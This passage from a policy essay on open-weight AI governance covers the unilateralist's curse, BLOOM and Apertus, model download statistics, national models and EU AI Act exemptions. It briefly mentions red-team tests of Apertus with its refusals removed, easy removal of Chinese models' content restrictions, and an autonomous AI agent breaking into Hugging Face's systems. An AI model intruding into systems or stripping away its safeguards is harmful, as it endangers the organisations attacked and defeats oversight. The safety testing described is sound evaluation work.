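When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the step becomes more likely than it should be. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016. They assume that everyone wants only the common good, but that each person's estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm contains some error. If anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, whose estimate is also the most likely to be too high. In his published reply, Armstrong (2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much.

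Suppose ten developers each have a model that is in fact too dangerous to publish. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. A single developer correctly holds back with probability 0.95, so all ten hold back with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

With five developers the chance would be about 23%, and with twenty about 64%. The danger grows as more developers become able to build the model, even if none of them becomes more careless.

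This helps to answer an argument that Zuckerberg (2026) made in a post on X in September 2026. He wrote that every laboratory has both the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, since users do not want misaligned agents and the law can make companies pay for harm. He added that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety without asking others to do the same. These incentives probably reduce each laboratory's chance of a mistake, but Bostrom and colleagues assumed better motives than these, and the problem they described still arose. The incentives are also weaker for open weights, because the people harmed may not be customers, and it may be hard to establish who was responsible.

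Restricting a model also achieves little when another developer releases a similar one openly. OpenAI restricted DALL-E 2, but from August 2022 anyone who wanted to avoid those restrictions could use Stable Diffusion. If Stability AI never approved the earlier version of Stable Diffusion, as it maintains, the same thing happened among the model's own developers. The restrictions on LLaMA were weaker still, because any researcher with a copy could leak it.

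Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity": people in this position should hesitate to act when others who could have acted have not. They could talk to one another first, lower their confidence in their own judgement, or defer to the group through something like a majority vote. The choice of voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose the ten developers are also 5% likely to misjudge a safe model as dangerous:

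| Rule for the ten developers | Chance of publishing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 40% | almost zero |
| Six must agree | about 3 in a million | about 6 in 100,000 |
| All ten must agree | almost zero | 40% |

Giving everyone a veto therefore produces an equally large error in the opposite direction, because one overly pessimistic member of the group could block the release of a useful model. The group could release it later, but people would go without the benefits in the meantime. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, goes further and argues that acting without general consent usually benefits society. Whether that holds for AI depends on how much harm the worst release could do.

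The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that the ten developers judge independently. Developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and use many of the same safety tests. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5% however many developers there were, but voting would not reduce it, because they would all vote the wrong way together. Real developers fall somewhere between full independence and identical judgement, so the 40% is an illustration rather than a forecast. The calculation also ignores companies' commercial reasons to publish or hold back.

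Correlated mistakes are a good reason to include non-developers, as long as they bring different information or priorities. A majority vote among ten AI companies might well produce safer decisions than we have now, but it would still leave everyone else out.

### What the companies gave away and what they kept

Zuckerberg's case for open release resembles Mostaque's. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects the view that a few experts should decide what is best for humanity, and wants people to decide "what matters in their own lives". He told Axios that he worries more about centralisation than about the specific risks that others discuss. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* recounts one of his examples, in which the only person with a superintelligent lawyer would win regardless of the merits, but justice would be fairer if everyone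 had one.

The example works for disputes between individuals, but it also shows the limit of his argument, because all those lawyers would argue under laws that somebody else had passed. Similarly, people who download Muse Spark Open decide how to train and run their own copies, as the hospital did, but Meta decided which models to release, when, after which tests and under which licence.

Zuckerberg wants governments to leave that arrangement mostly alone. He warned that any policy delaying American releases, "even by a month", could put the country's lead at risk. He proposed that laboratories show governments unfinished models so that officials could find and fix security problems, which would give the state earlier information than Eshoo or the two senators had. But he presented this as a way to avoid slowing releases. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group,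 told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would disempower people and that governments should arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

The one change Meta has made to how it decides on releases is a new, independent board committee that can approve the safety criteria for releases and audit whether the company follows them. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, considers this a meaningful check, but points out that Zuckerberg's special voting shares let him effectively choose who sits on the board. Heath thinks the real test will be whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open two months later does not mention the committee. Even if the committee proves independent, its members answer to Meta's shareholders, and the people who use Meta's models or live with their effects have no say in who serves on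 it.

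## BLOOM and Apertus: models built in the open with public money

Stability AI and Meta released their models without consulting anyone outside a small group of developers. Two publicly funded projects tried to do better. In 2021 and 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 volunteers, built the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with nearly everything they had used to make it.

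### How BigScience organised its volunteers

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two organisations that built and ran Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. According to *BigScience*, the project's own case study (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), companies were training most large language models privately, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models were most likely to hurt. The project therefore promised openness, inclusion and responsibility in its request for computing time.

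The volunteers worked from May 2021 to July 2022, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). They started with ten proposed working groups and ended with 30, because participants could set up new ones. Some groups designed and trained the model, and others dealt with evaluation, data, law, ethics or the carbon footprint. Before making a decision, a group was supposed to address every concern from participants who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. The groups' chairs updated one another on a joint call every two weeks.

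The volunteers also wrote an ethical charter. They agreed that people could rank its values differently but could not dismiss any of them as less important. Few people joined the discussion until there was a draft to argue about, and the final vote was a questionnaire, which reached busy people but left less room for debate. The charter was a moral commitment that nobody could enforce, but *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, reports that it guided choices throughout the project.

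Developers often collect training text by scraping the web and filtering it automatically. BigScience had separate groups for finding sources, governing the data, preparing it and analysing it, partly so that people could choose the languages deliberately. The project began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide their processing. BLOOM ended up with 46 languages. This rule gave small groups of speakers real power over the model, but a language without volunteers could not be added.

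BLOOM's organisers worried about "helicopter research", in which a few distant institutions take a community's language data and keep control of the results. They approached national libraries, grassroots organisations and universities while the project's goals could still change. Volunteers who catalogued language resources could include material useful for their own work, even if BLOOM did not need it.

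The project should have settled its rules for governing data before it looked for sources. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so the groups had to work in parallel, with mixed success.

### Who took part and who had the last word

More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them. The 308 whose location was known lived in 38 countries on almost every continent, with the largest group in the United States. There is much less evidence about professions, because only 24 people answered the closing survey. Most of them were computer scientists, often with a second background in a field such as linguistics, statistics or law, and only a few came from outside computing. Most had joined as unpaid volunteers, so the project probably missed people who could not afford to work for nothing. Some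 respondents also disliked how much of the work was in English.

Nobody in BigScience had the formal power to settle a dispute. The project never became a legal entity, because setting one up would have taken too long. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own resources. It also supplied two programme managers and hosted most of the discussions. Akiki and colleagues, three of whom worked at Hugging Face, doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. Hugging Face therefore had considerable informal influence over the project, although no company owned it.

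The founders had also decided in advance to build a very large language model and make it available to researchers. Volunteers could influence how it was built but had little say over whether to build it.

BigScience's volunteers helped decide what data went into BLOOM, which languages it would learn and what its users could do with it. These are governance decisions, although Seger and colleagues use BigScience as an example of democratising the development of AI, not its governance. Their description is right for the general public, but the volunteers had far more influence over BLOOM than people who downloaded Stable Diffusion had over that model. The volunteers gained this influence by joining before training began, which people who only download the finished weights cannot do.

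### A licence that bans listed uses

Volunteers in BigScience's legal and ethical group wrote a Responsible AI Licence for BLOOM. It lets anyone use, change and share the model free of charge, except for banned purposes. These include spreading falsehoods in order to harm people, giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and producing information for use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum cases. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative has to impose the same restrictions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 projects, credits BigScience with pioneering licensing norms for open language models. The developers of Stable Diffusion adapted the licence for their own release in August 2022.

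BLOOM's licence would be even harder to enforce than a company's, because BigScience had no organisation that could go to court. Someone with rights in the model might sue, but it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. An asylum seeker whose case officer used BLOOM would probably have no rights under the licence, because it is an agreement between the model's owners and its users. The licence is most likely to influence companies whose lawyers read licences, which are not the users most likely to commit fraud with a model.

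The restrictions also disqualify BLOOM as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, and under the G7's labels it would be "Weights Available AI", like many corporate models. The large group that wrote BLOOM's terms chose to limit what people could do with the model. This fits Seger and colleagues' prediction that a public with a real say might restrict access, though the volunteers were mostly computer scientists.

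### Who paid for Apertus and set its aims

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre contributed more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to Apertus and related research, according to EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*. The ETH Board, which supervises Switzerland's federal universities of technology, also provided funding. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner.

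The leaders of the Apertus project are Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), says their main aims were to use training data lawfully and to serve languages that other developers neglect. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds that the project trains specialists, since few students get to work on a modern AI model.

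Companies have an organised way to get involved. In a presentation, Schlag (2026) invited small firms to join a circle that receives resources and updates, and offered strategic partners a way to contribute to the research through multi-year funding or donation agreements. Swiss residents outside research and business have no comparable route.

The Apertus team published the weights of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It also published the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, its tests and copies of the model from different stages of training. The Apache licence allows any use. heise online's *Apertus tested* places Apertus in a small group of models, including OLMo, whose developers publish everything.

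Website owners had some influence over the training data for Apertus. They can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors to stay away, and the Apertus team applied the refusals it found in January 2025 to text that others had collected years earlier. This let many people who do not build AI withhold their own pages, but not affect anything else in the model. Owners who refused after January 2025 were too late for the first version.

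As at Meta, the researchers who built Apertus also decided whether it was safe to release. They knew that anyone could remove a published model's refusals, so they tested it with the refusals bypassed, for example by asking for help with improvised chemical weapons. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they found nothing that justified a delay. The tests seem sensible for a model of this ability, but they were not an independent check.

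### The Swiss AI Charter

For controversial topics, the team wrote a charter of 11 articles drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. It then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. About 88% passed a basic attention check. Agreement averaged 97.3% among those with an opinion, and about 91% with the undecided included.

The survey shows that people would accept the charter, but it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the charter captures shared Swiss values. Respondents had no part in writing the text they judged, and almost anybody would agree that a chatbot should be accurate and avoid harm. It is harder to say what the chatbot should do when two articles conflict. In a second exercise, respondents ranked the articles by importance, and those on collective decisions and on resolving conflicts between values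 came out relatively low.

The team had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. Apertus was then trained to favour the answers with higher scores. For uncontroversial topics, the scores came from a model built on Meta's Llama. Open weights gave the Swiss researchers tools they would otherwise have had to build, but scores based on two foreign companies' models also influenced how a "sovereign" Swiss model behaves.

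The team said in 2025 that it planned to open the charter to other institutions and communities. Outsiders have since contributed in more technical ways, which can improve the model but don't give them a vote on its purpose. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for speakers of Romansh, says its translation system helped to improve Apertus in that language, according to the trade-press article *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports a deal with the Swiss company Proton that lets users of its AI assistant volunteer feedback for the researchers.

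### What people have done with Apertus

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that the project knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivatives. Some early users had called the model "unusable". Liip, a Zurich digital agency, had still not used it for clients, mainly because the model's answers did not stick closely enough to the sources provided.

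The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. BLOOM's licence might have prohibited the migration office's use, since it bans producing information for immigration cases. Apertus's Apache licence leaves the decision to the canton, which answers to its voters. This seems better for a public office, though it offers no protection against less accountable users.

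Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The tool could help voters hold politicians to account, and Bajour is sharing it with other newsrooms. The tool does not need a fully open model, although Bajour's editor says transparency was a reason for choosing Apertus.

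Current AI, an international partnership that wants to create a public alternative to commercial AI, built an experimental chatbot on Apertus. It chose the model after comparing open-weight models on criteria such as data origin and governance. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* states that EPFL does not run the chatbot or manage its users' data. An organisation that uses a fully open model therefore makes the same decisions about its own copy as it would if only the weights were open.

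### Why open weights are not yet a commons

A commons is a resource that a community manages together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, June 2026) proposes governing AI this way, as an alternative to control by companies or the state. It starts from an old argument about a pasture that anyone can use. Each herder gains from adding another animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders overgraze the land. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that real communities had often avoided this for centuries by making their own rules about who could use a resource and how. The pasture in the argument is not a commons in this sense, because nobody manages it.

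Copying a set of weights does not use them up, but selecting and documenting the data, hosting the files, defending the licence and paying for computing take labour and money that can run out. Garrido-Merchán therefore looks for shared control over five layers: data, computing, models, knowledge (including tests and documentation) and energy. He also applies Ostrom's eight principles for lasting institutions. One is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, a condition that a typical corporate release does not meet.

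| Layer | BLOOM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Volunteers chose the sources and languages. | The research team chose; website owners could withhold their own pages. |
| Computing | French public bodies granted time on their machine. | The national centre grants time; researchers can apply for some of it. |
| Model | Volunteers drafted the licence. | The project leads decide on new versions. |
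| Knowledge | Volunteers designed tests in open groups. | The team publishes its tests and methods for anyone to check. |
| Energy | Volunteers studied the carbon footprint. | The national centre decides; it runs on hydropower. |

Garrido-Merchán names BigScience as an example at the model layer, and for its participants it did work much like a commons while it lasted. Some groups carried on or started new projects afterwards, but no body remained through which BLOOM's users could change its rules or commission a successor. Apertus, by contrast, has public institutions that can keep improving the model, and they released version 1.5 in July 2026, but a few researchers make the main decisions.

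The communities Ostrom studied could also usually tell who their members were. People in a fishing village know who fishes, but a language model might affect almost anyone. If the people who contribute data and labour run the commons, they may overlook a loan applicant affected by the model just as easily as a company would. Shared control helps the public only if it includes people outside the group of contributors.

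### The case for full openness

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he argues that developers should also publish the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an account of the data thorough enough to audit. He also wants outsiders to have a real way to contribute. With only the weights, researchers cannot trace how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or check whom the data leaves out. Landay wants universities to build models that are open in this fuller sense, because universities can plan beyond the next product and publish work for others to check.

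Apertus is close to what he describes, and there is some evidence that the extra openness matters. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model, which open weights alone would not have told them.

Landay goes further and says that if a model is fully open, anyone can "hold it accountable". People can find and publish its faults, but they cannot make the developers fix them. Swiss voters have some indirect influence over Apertus through the politicians who fund and oversee the universities, and they would have the same influence if the universities kept the model closed. The people in Singapore who use the adapted version have no such influence, even if they can read all of the code.

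### The gap in capability and money

An essay published by Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses BLOOM to argue that open development can decentralise power over AI. It describes BLOOM as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old, and counts public supercomputing centres among the few organisations able to compete with the largest companies. Apertus gives little reason for optimism that they can. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino firm that uses and likes the model, told Ibrahim that Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

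Apertus also performed worse than open-weight models of similar size. In the developers' own tests of coding and mathematics, the larger Apertus averaged 54%, compared with 74% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 75% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It did better on languages, and before the final stages of training it scored highest of the models tested on a multilingual reasoning benchmark.

Openness accounts for part of the gap, since the team refused data that other developers use. The team had also not yet applied a kind of reinforcement learning that improves mathematics and coding. Money is another factor. The main training run took about 6 million GPU hours, which would cost $12 million to $18 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. That is near the bottom of the range that Seger, Dreksler and colleagues gave for a new foundation model in 2023. Current AI is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five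 years, which would be a much larger public effort.

Schlag says Apertus is not meant to compete with the leading companies' models. That is reasonable for a translation service, but it limits how much the public gains from having its own model. If people use a stronger commercial model for most purposes, its developer still decides how it behaves.

Catching up would also take resources from other research. At its peak, training Apertus used 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs on Alps, the Swiss supercomputer. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that people disagree about how to divide the public computing time. In its third call for large projects, the Swiss AI Initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU hours to research teams. Scientists can compete for a share of the computing time, but other residents have to rely on public bodies to decide how much goes to building a national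 model.

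## Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek: who steers development after the weights are out

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, adapted Apertus because its researchers needed to know what was in the training data. However, *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that the programme chose Qwen3, from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, for Singapore's flagship language model. Most developers likewise start from a model that a large company has trained, and since 2025 that company has increasingly been Chinese.

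### How the MIT and Hugging Face study counted downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) studies Hugging Face's weekly download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to internal records. The team counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the site, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most popular in at least one week, trained annotators also recorded details such as the architecture and whether the developer had disclosed the training data.

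Old models distort download counts because software keeps fetching them automatically. For instance, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, outdated model in its own tests. The team therefore counted only downloads of models less than a year old in its main figures.

For models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Both were behind individuals with no listed organisation (33.8%) and international or online groups (23.8%). The data do not include individuals' countries, so an American who publishes models alone does not count towards the American share.

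The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* takes very different figures from the same study, with 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Individuals and online groups together have about 21% instead of 58%. The difference most likely comes from who gets credit for modified models. If a volunteer fine-tunes Llama and a thousand people download the result, those downloads can be credited to the volunteer or to Meta. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use each in different charts. China leads either way, but the choice of method determines whether independent developers look dominant or marginal.

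### Independent developers and repackagers

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. After the release of Stable Diffusion, thousands of people began making adapters, small add-on files that can, for example, teach a model an artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Companies' share fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

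Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of each supplier's squared market share. Four equal suppliers score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the score is 0.52. The index fell for several years but began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of downloads of new models.

Much of what independent developers publish is someone else's model in a more convenient form. For example, a quantised model stores each weight less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. Three groups that specialise in this repackaging, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Hugging Face (2026) observes that intermediaries like these now steer much of what typical users can run. They have some power because an unconverted model is of little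 use to someone with a laptop, but they depend on a company to train the model first.

### The figures for 2026

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models, excluding image generators and other specialised systems. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. Hugging Face counted downloads of all kinds of models and put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. *China is winning the open source AI race* (daily.dev) gives the American share in the same data.

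| Who counted | What they counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of new models, year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | All downloads, year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |

Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese lead. By March 2026, people had downloaded its models 942 million times, compared with 476 million for Llama. Developers based 44% of new derivative models on Meta's models in August 2024, but 11% in February 2026, when Qwen's share was 69%.

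Qwen is well ahead on each of the following counts, though the totals vary by source. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with Google's models next at 82,506. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, and 3 billion downloads in six months. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts Qwen's downloads for the first seven months of the year at about 2 billion.

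### What downloads miss

A download is a request for a file, so an automated test that fetches a tiny model every hour can add thousands to the count, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. The count also misses people who use cloud companies' own copies and the many who get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. theCUBE Research reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search software compare sentences, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, although it is years old and cannot hold a conversation.

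A different measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models and counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that the models process. In January 2026, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data on open models. DeepSeek led with 31.1%, followed by the electronics company Xiaomi with 27.2%. Qwen is the usual choice for people who want to build something, but DeepSeek was used more on OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because its customers and selection of models are unrepresentative.

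The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of AI use by tokens but only 4% of revenue. These measures cannot show whether the people using a model had any effect on the next one.

### What a base model settles in advance

Some of the defaults that people inherit from a base model are harder to change than others.

The architecture is the most fixed part of a released model. DeepSeek's R1 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each piece of text, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. This saves computation, which matters to Chinese companies because American export controls limit their access to chips. But a user still has to store all 671 billion weights, and few people can. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights. Most developers therefore depend on a company that also publishes small models,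 as Alibaba does. In February 2026, six of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined.

A widely used model tends to keep its lead because the people who build on it also write guides, adapt software to it and publish converted copies, which makes it the easiest starting point for the next person. Researchers also have a reason to use the same model as others if they want to compare results. Well-funded developers build on existing models too. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's August figures, most American open releases with more than 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models.

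The original developer also chooses which languages a model supports. Qwen3 supports 119, compared with BLOOM's 46. But three speakers of a missing language could get it added to BLOOM before training, whereas speakers of a language that Qwen handles badly have to fix the finished model.

Refusals and political limits can also pass to derivatives. Companies that want to offer a model legally in China have to follow the state's content rules, which Meinhardt and colleagues explain affect everything from the collection of training data to fine-tuning. If a Thai company retrained such a model to answer questions about insurance, its examples would probably not mention Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests, so the model might keep any evasions on those subjects, and the company might never notice.

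Meinhardt and colleagues call the potential for Chinese state preferences to reach users elsewhere "real", but they do not trace a particular restriction from a base model into a derivative. They also note that investigators have removed the restrictions fairly easily and that many businesses are not deterred by them. The restrictions are therefore most likely to survive where the derivative's developer does not look for them or does not care about them.

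Users can also benefit from choosing among models whose developers set different restrictions. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The AI Wire, leading closed models refused when staff tried to use them to analyse the captured attack code. The staff finished the work by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines.

### Whether openness strengthens the original developer

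In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) reject the idea that open AI will spread power as people once hoped open-source software would. They point out that AI needs expensive resources that are "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). They developed the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024).

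Widder and colleagues accept that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend an open model. But openness does not give outsiders the computing power, data and labour they need to train a rival, or the large company's cloud service they usually need to reach customers. People who improve the model and write software for it also make it more valuable to the company that released it. Widder and colleagues also object to powerful companies using vague claims about openness to influence policy, whether the companies are promising innovation and democracy or warning of danger.

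Alibaba's team had published only 54 of the 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Volunteers and other companies published the rest for free. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and Meinhardt and colleagues expect that Singapore's choice of Qwen may bring it customers from across Southeast Asia. Nvidia and AMD, which make AI chips, each published more than 200 open models in 2026, partly to show what their hardware can do. As theCUBE Research warns, a company that adopts open weights may still depend on a particular cloud, chip or set of tools.

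Llama's decline is a problem for the argument, because in late 2024 Meta had everything that was supposed to entrench it, including the most derivatives and a large community of volunteers. Llama's share of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data then fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although the data cover only each month's ten most popular models. Developers could fine-tune a better model from someone else, so the volunteers' work did not keep them with Meta. But most of them moved to Alibaba, another very large company with its own data centres. Widder and colleagues therefore seem right that power stays with companies that have the resources, but no single company can count on keeping it.

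The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, had been one of the country's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change to competitive pressure from the success of freely licensed models. Other companies also loosened their terms. Alibaba had restricted two sizes of Qwen2.5 to research, but it released Qwen3 under the same Apache licence as Apertus.

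Baidu's case is better evidence than Meta's return to open weights that the option to leave can affect a release decision. The Chinese government was also encouraging open-source AI at the time, so competition may not have been the only cause. The pressure again came from rivals and customers, not the wider public.

### Groups outside the large laboratories

The strongest case for independent influence on research comes from image generation. Models of the same type as Stable Diffusion went from less than 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year, and hobbyists did much of the adapting. Methods that suit people without a data centre spread in the following years. Quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues describe this period as a shift from industry-led development to grassroots innovation.

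Robotics may be a newer example. Robotics datasets on Hugging Face grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, becoming the site's largest category. Volunteers contributed data that others can use for training, including recordings of robots doing household tasks. However, Hugging Face provides the main software for this work and also sells robots, so the community is not entirely independent of the company's plans.

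These figures are good evidence that outsiders have changed what people build and how, but weaker evidence that they have changed what the largest laboratories choose to research, since a laboratory can benefit from a community's adapters and conversions without changing its own plans.

The developers of scikit-learn had a more direct effect on a government. Scikit-learn is a free library of machine-learning tools that started in French public research and now has more than 3.8 billion downloads. The Tony Blair Institute's policy paper *Open Source* (2026) recounts that the library's maintainers persuaded the French government that everyday tools deserve public money as much as famous AI models do. This is governance influence because it affected a decision about public spending. But unlike people who adapt Qwen, scikit-learn's developers never had to rely on a large company to train a model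 for them first, because the library runs on modest hardware.

### National models built on foreign weights

The Tony Blair Institute wrote its paper for "middle powers", countries with strong technology sectors that cannot compete with the United States and China at the frontier. It advises their governments to adapt an existing open model to their languages and needs rather than train a national language model from scratch, and to spend the savings on data, tools and skilled people. A frontier model costs billions of dollars, would probably fall behind within months and would still run on foreign chips. The Institute also thinks most of the economic value will come from using and adapting AI.

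Ukraine is building a national model on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. In the paper's foreword, Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, writes that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". India, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden have also built national models on existing ones.

Ukraine controls its own copy, as the hospital did, but Google decides whether to release another Gemma, how large it will be and what its licence will allow. If Google stopped publishing weights, as Meta did for a time, Ukraine could keep its current model but would need a new base model to keep up. It could still use its datasets and engineers with the new model, which is why the Institute argues that the ability to build models is worth more than any one model.

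The Institute warns that a country may adopt a model and then find itself tied to the cloud service and chips that work best with it. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. A country's businesses may also build so many products around one family of models that switching becomes expensive. The Institute concludes that adopting open models does not by itself prevent either problem. Meinhardt and colleagues agree, and add that people who use a Chinese company's own app or online service, instead of running the weights themselves, may expose their data to the Chinese government.

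Some governments have rejected the advice and funded their own models. South Korea chose five national champions in 2025, and in February 2026 three South Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending list at once. Hugging Face thinks such investments are already succeeding, partly because developers often prefer models that represent their own language well. The Swiss model Apertus offers evidence for both sides. It trailed the best models from the start, as the Institute would predict, but its team could honour website owners' refusals to have their content used before training began, which Ukraine cannot do for Gemma.

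China is the best example of a country that went from adapting foreign weights to supplying its own. Many of its laboratories began by building on Llama, and about two years later American companies were building on Qwen. But China had giant technology companies, a large pool of trained engineers and state support for computing infrastructure. A middle power that fine-tunes Gemma has few of these advantages and may continue to depend on weights from abroad.

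The Institute suggests that such countries could gain more influence by agreeing on common tests for the models that public bodies buy, and by pooling their purchasing so that suppliers have a reason to pass the tests. This might well work, but the influence would come from the size of the contract, so governments could use it on suppliers of closed models too.

For a country's residents, the important decision is often which base model the government picks. Officials in Singapore and Ukraine made that choice. More than 23 million people use Diia, the Ukrainian state's app, which is due to include an AI assistant. Users who dislike how the assistant behaves can complain to the ministry, which can retrain or replace the model, but they have no comparable way to influence the company that trained the base model.

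## The European Union's AI Act: how open models got their exemptions

Officials in Singapore and Ukraine could choose which foreign model to build on, but they could not set the rules its developer had to follow. The European Union can set such rules because any company that offers a model on the EU market must obey EU law, wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places fewer requirements on developers who release their models openly. Open-source organisations, a French start-up and three governments pressed for lighter rules while the EU was negotiating the text.

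### What the Act exempts

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which developers can build many systems on. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) lists four exemptions for free and open-source releases.

| Provision | What the developer is spared | What still applies |
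|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12), AI systems | The whole Act | All the relevant rules, if the system is prohibited or high-risk, talks to people or generates content |
| Article 25(4), tools and components inside another company's high-risk system | Giving that company written documentation | The other company's own duties |
| Article 53(2), general-purpose models | Technical documentation for regulators, and a guide for companies that build on the model | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
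| Article 54(6), general-purpose models from outside the EU | Appointing a representative in the EU | The same two duties |

The exemption for whole systems has very little effect, because the Act imposes almost no duties for the systems it covers, such as spam filters. *Open Source and AI*, by inno3, calls the exemption largely formal. A bank that uses an open model to assess loan applications is running a high-risk system, so its applicants are due the same protection as if the model were closed.

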